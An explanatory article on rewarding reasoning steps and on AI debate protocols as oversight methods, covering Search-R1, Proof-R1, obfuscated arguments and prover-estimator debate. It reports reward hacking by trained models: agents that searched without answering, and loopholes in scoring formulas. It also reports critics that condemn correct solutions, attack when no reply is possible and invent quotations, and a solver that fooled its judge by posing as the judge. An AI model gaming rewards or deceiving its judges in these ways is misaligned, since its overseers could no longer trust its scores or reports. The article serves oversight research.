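Before building the graph, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried a reward based on the first error. The annotator found the first wrong step in a failed attempt, and the steps before it earned credit, with earlier steps earning more. The results below are relative to training without step rewards.

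| Task | Structure | Effect of the first-error reward |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Chain | Success rose by 3.2 points |
| WebShop | Separate requirements | Score fell by 42 points |
| Search-R1 (look up facts, then answer a question) | Searches leading to an answer | Success fell to 0% |

In WebShop, agents earned credit for sensible browsing that never led to a purchase. In Search-R1, 96% of attempts never gave an answer, because searching earned a high reward with little risk and giving an answer added nothing. These were early trials with different set-ups, so their effect sizes can't be compared with those of the later results, but a fall to zero is clear without a careful comparison.

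The cut-off wasn't the only cause, however. In a later Search-R1 run, agents trained with the dependency graph failed in the same way. From training step 330, they ran three searches for every question and got none right, because they could keep most of their progress score without answering. The researchers then added a bonus for answering and a penalty for ending without an answer. With the graph, bonus and penalty together, accuracy reached 41.6%, compared with 39.5% without step rewards. With the bonus and penalty alone, agents stopped searching and scored 24.6%.

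A reward for arguments would need the same balance. An AI system rewarded only for good steps could fill the bridge report with accurate measurements and never recommend anything, while a system rewarded mainly for giving a recommendation might skip the measurements.

### Loopholes in the partial-credit formula

Uncapped rewards for changes in progress add up to the final progress over a whole attempt, so undoing a step and redoing it gains nothing. This works only if losses count too. In an early ALFWorld experiment that rewarded gains and ignored losses, the number of rewarded steps per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3 during training, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%.

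The cap of 0.3 reopens the loophole slightly. Take a chain of three verified requirements with λ = 1. Breaking the first one lowers progress by 0.83, but the cap reduces the penalty to 0.3. Repairing it earns 0.3 and verifying it again earns another 0.3, so the agent returns to its starting state with a net gain of 0.3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 57,600 training attempts. Between 1.2% and 1.5% of attempts contained a break followed by a repair, and the share showed no upward trend, so the agents don't seem to have learned to exploit the loophole.

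Another loophole is that a new mistake can raise the score of later steps, because the formula measures distance to the nearest failure. With enough branches, this can happen right next to the original error. Suppose the engineer uses B, the fatigue life, to support two claims directly: F, and a new claim H that the bridge will need a weight limit. A has failed and λ = 1. The combined score of B, F and H is

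e⁻¹ + 2e⁻² = 0.64

Now suppose the engineer also makes a mistake in B itself. B falls to zero, but F and H are now one arrow from the nearest failure instead of two, and the combined score becomes

0 + 2e⁻¹ = 0.74

The score has gone up even though the argument has got worse. More generally, if B has k direct dependents, breaking it raises their combined score whenever k is greater than 1 / (1 − e^(−λ)). Two dependents are enough at λ = 1, and three at λ = 0.5.

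This follows from the formula, and there is no report of a system exploiting it. The training tasks gave agents almost no opportunity to do so. The researchers' rule and one that always applies the strongest discount gave identical progress scores on every WebShop graph and 99.8% of ALFWorld graphs. Long arguments branch more and go deeper, so measuring from the farthest failure matters more for them.

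### Rewarding only the steps behind the answer

Another way to discourage padding is to give credit for a right answer only to the steps that the answer depends on. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this with Proof-R1, a method for training language models on logic puzzles. For each step, the model must name the premises it uses, the conclusion it draws and the rule of logic that connects them. Proof-R1 then calculates two rewards.

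One reward depends on a formal check, in which a solver looks for a case where the named premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion joins a store of accepted facts that later steps may cite. A step that cites a rejected conclusion is also rejected, so this is literal full invalidation. A step that passes every check gets 1, one that follows but misuses the rule gets 0.3, and one that doesn't follow gets at most 0.1.

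The other reward depends on the final answer. A program traces the arrows backwards from the answer to find every step the answer relies on, directly or indirectly. Only those steps share the credit if the answer is right, or the blame if it is wrong. In the bridge report, tracing back from C reaches F and G, then B and E, then A and D. The trace would leave out the ten useless statements about the bridge's length.

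The researchers trained versions of the method with one part missing and tested them on the hard questions in ProverQA, a collection of logic puzzles. The figures are average accuracy.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.9% | 92.6% |
| All steps share credit for the answer | 41.4% | 89.6% |
| No formal check | 37.9% | 90.3% |

Both parts helped both models. Limiting the credit also brought the proofs' level of detail closer to that of the reference proofs, as expected if the limit discourages padding.

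It doesn't remove the incentive completely. A valid step that the answer never uses still earns the reward for passing the formal check, although a separate test lowers the score of steps that make only trivial progress. A system might also learn to cite a useless step as an extra premise so that the useless step shares the credit for the answer. The solver would still accept the inference, since adding a premise never stops a conclusion from following. The check on the rule of logic might catch some of these cases.

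Under strict invalidation, F fails if it cites both B and E, so a system would score higher by citing E alone. That is fine in a logic puzzle, where one valid proof settles the question, but it would discourage an engineer from offering a second, independent reason that might be useful if the inspection turned out to be wrong.

Proof-R1 handles hidden dependencies well. If the engineer derived the fatigue life from the design table without citing the traffic count, the solver would reject the step because the result doesn't follow from the cited premises. But the puzzles come with premises that the solver takes as true. If the false traffic count were one of them, the solver would accept it, so a person, another AI model or an opponent in a debate would still have to challenge it.

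## Letting an opponent choose which step to attack

A scoring rule, however strict, doesn't help if nobody finds the failed step, and a judge with little time can't check every step of a long argument. In debate, a second AI system looks for the failed step and gains if it finds it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict deciding the reward.

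### Checking one path

In recursive debate, the first debater splits a claim into subclaims that together establish it. The opponent picks one to dispute, the first debater splits that one, and they continue until the disputed subclaim is simple enough for the judge to assess. The judge rules on that subclaim alone, and if it is false, the first debater loses the debate.

Suppose the bridge report relied only on the fatigue life and left out the inspection. The first debater supports C with F and G, and the opponent picks F. The next choices lead through B to A. The judge compares 12,000 vehicles with the official count and rejects the recommendation without reading the design table or the cost comparison.

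Letting an opponent choose which step to attack is full invalidation, because one false subclaim invalidates every claim that depends on it. The opponent does the searching instead of the judge. If the first debater splits a 1,000-step argument into ten parts at each level, the opponent needs three choices to reach a single step, and the judge makes one local judgment instead of 1,000. If that step is correct, the judge has some reason to trust the other 999, because an opponent trying to win would have attacked a flawed step. The strength of that reason depends on how well the opponent can find flaws. The 2018 theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power.

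### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested recursive debate by having people argue about physics problems in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

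They give a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false claim, the debater picks another statement that neither side can check and that has about a 50% chance of being true. Say the false claim is that the bridge will collapse next year, and the other statement is that its steel came from a certain foundry. The debater asserts two things:

- The steel came from that foundry.
- If the steel came from that foundry, the bridge will collapse next year.

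The two assertions together imply the false claim, and exactly one of them is false. (A logician counts an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.) The opponent would have to find out about the steel to say which one. The debater can then defend each assertion with two more, using a new uncheckable statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false.

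Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them needed, and one flaw. An opponent who knows where the flaw is can reach it by halving the argument ten times. If the opponent doesn't know, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, and would need to check 500 for a 50% chance. If all 20 steps pass, a judge who initially thought the argument was equally likely to have no flaws or one should raise the chance that it is flawless only from 50% to 50.5%.

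The opponent could truthfully object that the argument must have a flaw somewhere. But if the judge accepted this as a refutation, honest long arguments would lose too. Suppose a careful author gets one step in 1,000 wrong. Then 63% of the author's 1,000-step arguments contain at least one flaw. A judge who rejected any argument that probably had a flaw would reject all of these arguments, including the 37% that have none, even if the judge never mistook a correct step for a flawed one. A dishonest opponent could make the same objection to a flawless argument, and the judge would see much the same debate.

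An honest debater can sometimes persuade the judge by showing that a mistake in their argument would be easy to find. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has found them. One debater uses a standard test, and a proof that the test works, to show that the factors exist. The other claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which could factor the number. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so the lack of a known error in the proof is stronger evidence that the proof is correct. Barnes adds that in physics, an expert's suspicion may be only a sense that an approach will get messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

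Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a bad one, which requires the argument to be short or to fail only when many steps are wrong. If at least 50 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion failed, 20 random checks would catch a flaw in about 64% of the failed arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the opponent's task. The first debater, called the prover, still splits claims into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses which subclaim to debate next.

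The payoffs depend on the number of levels, d, and on a number ρ (rho), which measures how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its subclaims:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw follows that probability. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover gets 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
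3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Another random draw picks one combination. An agreed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0).
5. If the prover said "too low", it gets that result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it gets the reverse, and if it said "about right", it gets nothing.
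6. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2. At the last level, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Each level counts ρ times as much as the one before, and the judge's verdict counts most.

Suppose the prover defends the 1,000-step argument with one flaw and splits it into tenths at each level. The estimator knows the conclusion is false but has no idea where the flaw is. It gives the conclusion a probability of 0, each block of 100 steps 0.9, each block of ten 0.99 and each single step 0.999. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing on average before the last level. At that level, if the prover says "too low" about a step, it gains 0.001 when the step is correct, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 when the step is flawed, so its average gain is zero. To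 do better, the prover would have to know something about the flaw's location that the estimator doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable enough, its average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average score to roughly that amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that lies half the time can therefore expect about half the honest score. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, and it holds even if the subclaims are too hard for either side.

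The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. But that factor grows as 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, 8^q is about a billion, so the splits have to be small. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find a similar strategy some other way.

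### What counts as a stable argument

Suppose each subclaim separately has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors may occur together in any pattern. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. (The 2025 version defined stability differently, but its main theorem contained an error, which three of the researchers found and corrected.)

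In the bridge report, B needs both A and D. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, B could fail up to 2% of the time, so ρ is 2. F fails only if both of its independent reasons fail, which can happen at most 1% of the time, so ρ is 1. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the question is whether a majority of studies support a drug, and two-thirds do. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4.

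An argument can therefore meet the condition even if one doubtful premise could overturn its conclusion. If the whole argument depends on a single premise, ρ is 1 and the debate goes straight to that premise. The difficulty arises when many steps could each overturn the conclusion, because the estimator can then divide a large doubt about the conclusion into small doubts about each step.

Take the 1,000-step argument again, but with every step correct. A dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The prover says "too low" each time and gains 0.001 when the judge confirms the last step. If the estimator had admitted at the start that the conclusion was true, it would have paid 1/ρ⁴:

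| Value of ρ | Estimator admits the truth | Estimator spreads false doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | pays 0.0001 | pays 0.001 |
| 4 | pays 0.0039 | pays 0.001 |

With ρ at 10, false doubt scores worse than honesty, so the protocol works. But the payoffs are so small that training would need about 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than checking every step. With ρ at 4, false doubt scores better than honesty, and the honest prover scores less than a stable argument would guarantee. Splitting the argument differently doesn't help. If all the steps are needed, the product of ρ across the levels is about 1,000 whether there are three levels with ρ at 10 or ten levels with ρ at 2.

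The protocol therefore doesn't work for long proofs, long calculations and computer programs in which any single bug is fatal, even when both debaters know the work is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable for claims that rest on fuzzy human judgments, since an argument that needs hundreds of such judgments to be exactly right deserves suspicion. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters prove the subclaims in Lean and debate only the rest. That wouldn't help much with an engineering report whose long calculation depends on estimates that nobody can formalize.

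### Giving the choice back to the opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true and which are false. The opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, the opponent draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so they don't have to know which subclaim is wrong. The debate then continues on the subclaim drawn.

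Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random will then find a mistake at least a quarter of the time. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and the opponent can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors.

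With ρ at 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 150 debates would catch it with a probability of 90%. If every claim split into 99, the full tree would have nearly a million claims at the bottom. These guarantees hold for each question separately, whereas a prover-estimator debate only limits a dishonest prover's average score over many questions. Each side's honest strategy also works whatever the other side does, which should make training easier.

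Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than random checking if the only way to learn whether a step is correct is to ask the judge. For an argument with 1,000 needed steps, 20 questions can't separate a sound version from every flawed one by more than 2 percentage points, which random checking already achieves. Improving on that would require another source of information, such as debaters who know where errors are likely.

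### How much the theory settles

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarized the first version of the protocol. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The 2020 post had asked how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. Barnes had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and thought the new protocol didn't solve the original examples. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change views much. The summary also leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

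Barnes sees two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because short, stable arguments support most things the debaters know. The honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to identify when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma. Such a protocol could accept some long arguments that the stability condition excludes.

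The theory also assumes that both debaters have similar knowledge and abilities. Irving acknowledged in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could make arguments that its opponent can't defend against. That limits what a weak but trusted AI system could achieve as the estimator.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

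Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator was updated after every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and the prover was updated by reinforcement learning after every fifth round. Neither improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. Runs with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters went no better, although the largest took four days for 120 rounds.

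Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence is weak. The prover hardly changed, so it didn't learn any strategy, good or bad, and with one update every five rounds it was updated at most 20 times. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had access to the passage. The theory requires a prover that can answer its own subclaims, and these models apparently couldn't.

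The training also departed from the protocol, because the estimator learned from a measure of accuracy instead of the payoffs. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing power, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their results show that the protocol doesn't work automatically with small models and noisy rewards, but leave open whether it would work with the much stronger models of late 2026.

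### Winning on a slip that doesn't matter

An opponent can also win unfairly by finding a real mistake that doesn't overturn the conclusion. If the bridge report includes the inspection again, F rests on both B and E. The opponent still chooses F, then B, then A, and the judge still finds that the traffic count is wrong. If the last subclaim decides the whole debate, the authority rejects the recommendation even though the inspection supports it. Literal full invalidation leads to the same error, but here the opponent gets a reward for causing it.

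The first debater could avoid the attack by leaving out the fatigue life, but the protocol by Li and colleagues makes that unnecessary. The first debater can instead list B as false, E as true, and F as true if either B or E is true. The opponent's random draw then always selects E. If the report also misstates the bridge's length, and no conclusion uses the length, the draw never selects that mistake.

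This protection has two gaps. First, if the first debater wrongly lists both B and E as true, the draw may select B, and the debater loses although F still has support. That may be a fair penalty for the false statement, but the verdict on the bridge is wrong. Second, the guarantee protects an honest first debater only if they answer every subclaim correctly. An opponent who ignored the calculated probabilities could pick the misstated length and win, so a program should make the draw.

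The rules that Barnes and Christiano used include another possible defence. In each round, a debater could dispute which answer is better, given everything said in that round. Barnes and Christiano added this option for arguments whose claims are each true but misleading together. An engineer could also use it to admit that the traffic count is wrong and argue that the bridge is unsafe anyway. The judge would then have to weigh the whole round, which loses some of the benefit of checking a single step.

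### What trained critics learn

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. Experiments from 2026 use stronger models and show what critics learn to attack. In these experiments, the critics respond to a whole solution, without recursion.

Wells and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, trained one model to both propose and criticize solutions to competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The proposed solutions improved, and with the weaker judge they became more accurate than when the model trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, often for falling short of a complete proof. In the longer version of the debate,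 it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing critics for objections the proposer can show are spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had more success with harder problems and a more capable judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that pretended to come from the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training on the true answers. After the peak, accuracy held steady with the critic and declined without it. This matters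 more than the difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps, with no critic, did worse than the ordinary format.

The critic in this experiment learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that mattered didn't change its behavior, because it was rewarded only for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The quibbles won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The judge had instructions to rule only on the final answer, which probably helped it dismiss objections that didn't affect the answer.

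The result also depended on a word limit for the critic. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Giving the solver a chance to reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

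Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) separates the effect of having a critic from the effect of training one. The group imitated training, rather than actually training the debaters, by generating many solutions and objections and favouring those that the judge scored best for each side. On programming problems, favouring the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the decline. Favouring the most effective objections added no measurable accuracy, but with only 28 questions across three kinds of task, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain. The critics, which had no private space to reason, also tended to raise several false objections before reaching a real flaw, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them.

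In all three experiments from 2026, the judge saw the whole solution, so the experiments don't test whether a judge who sees only one step can rely on an opponent to choose it. None of them included flaws designed so that neither side could find them.
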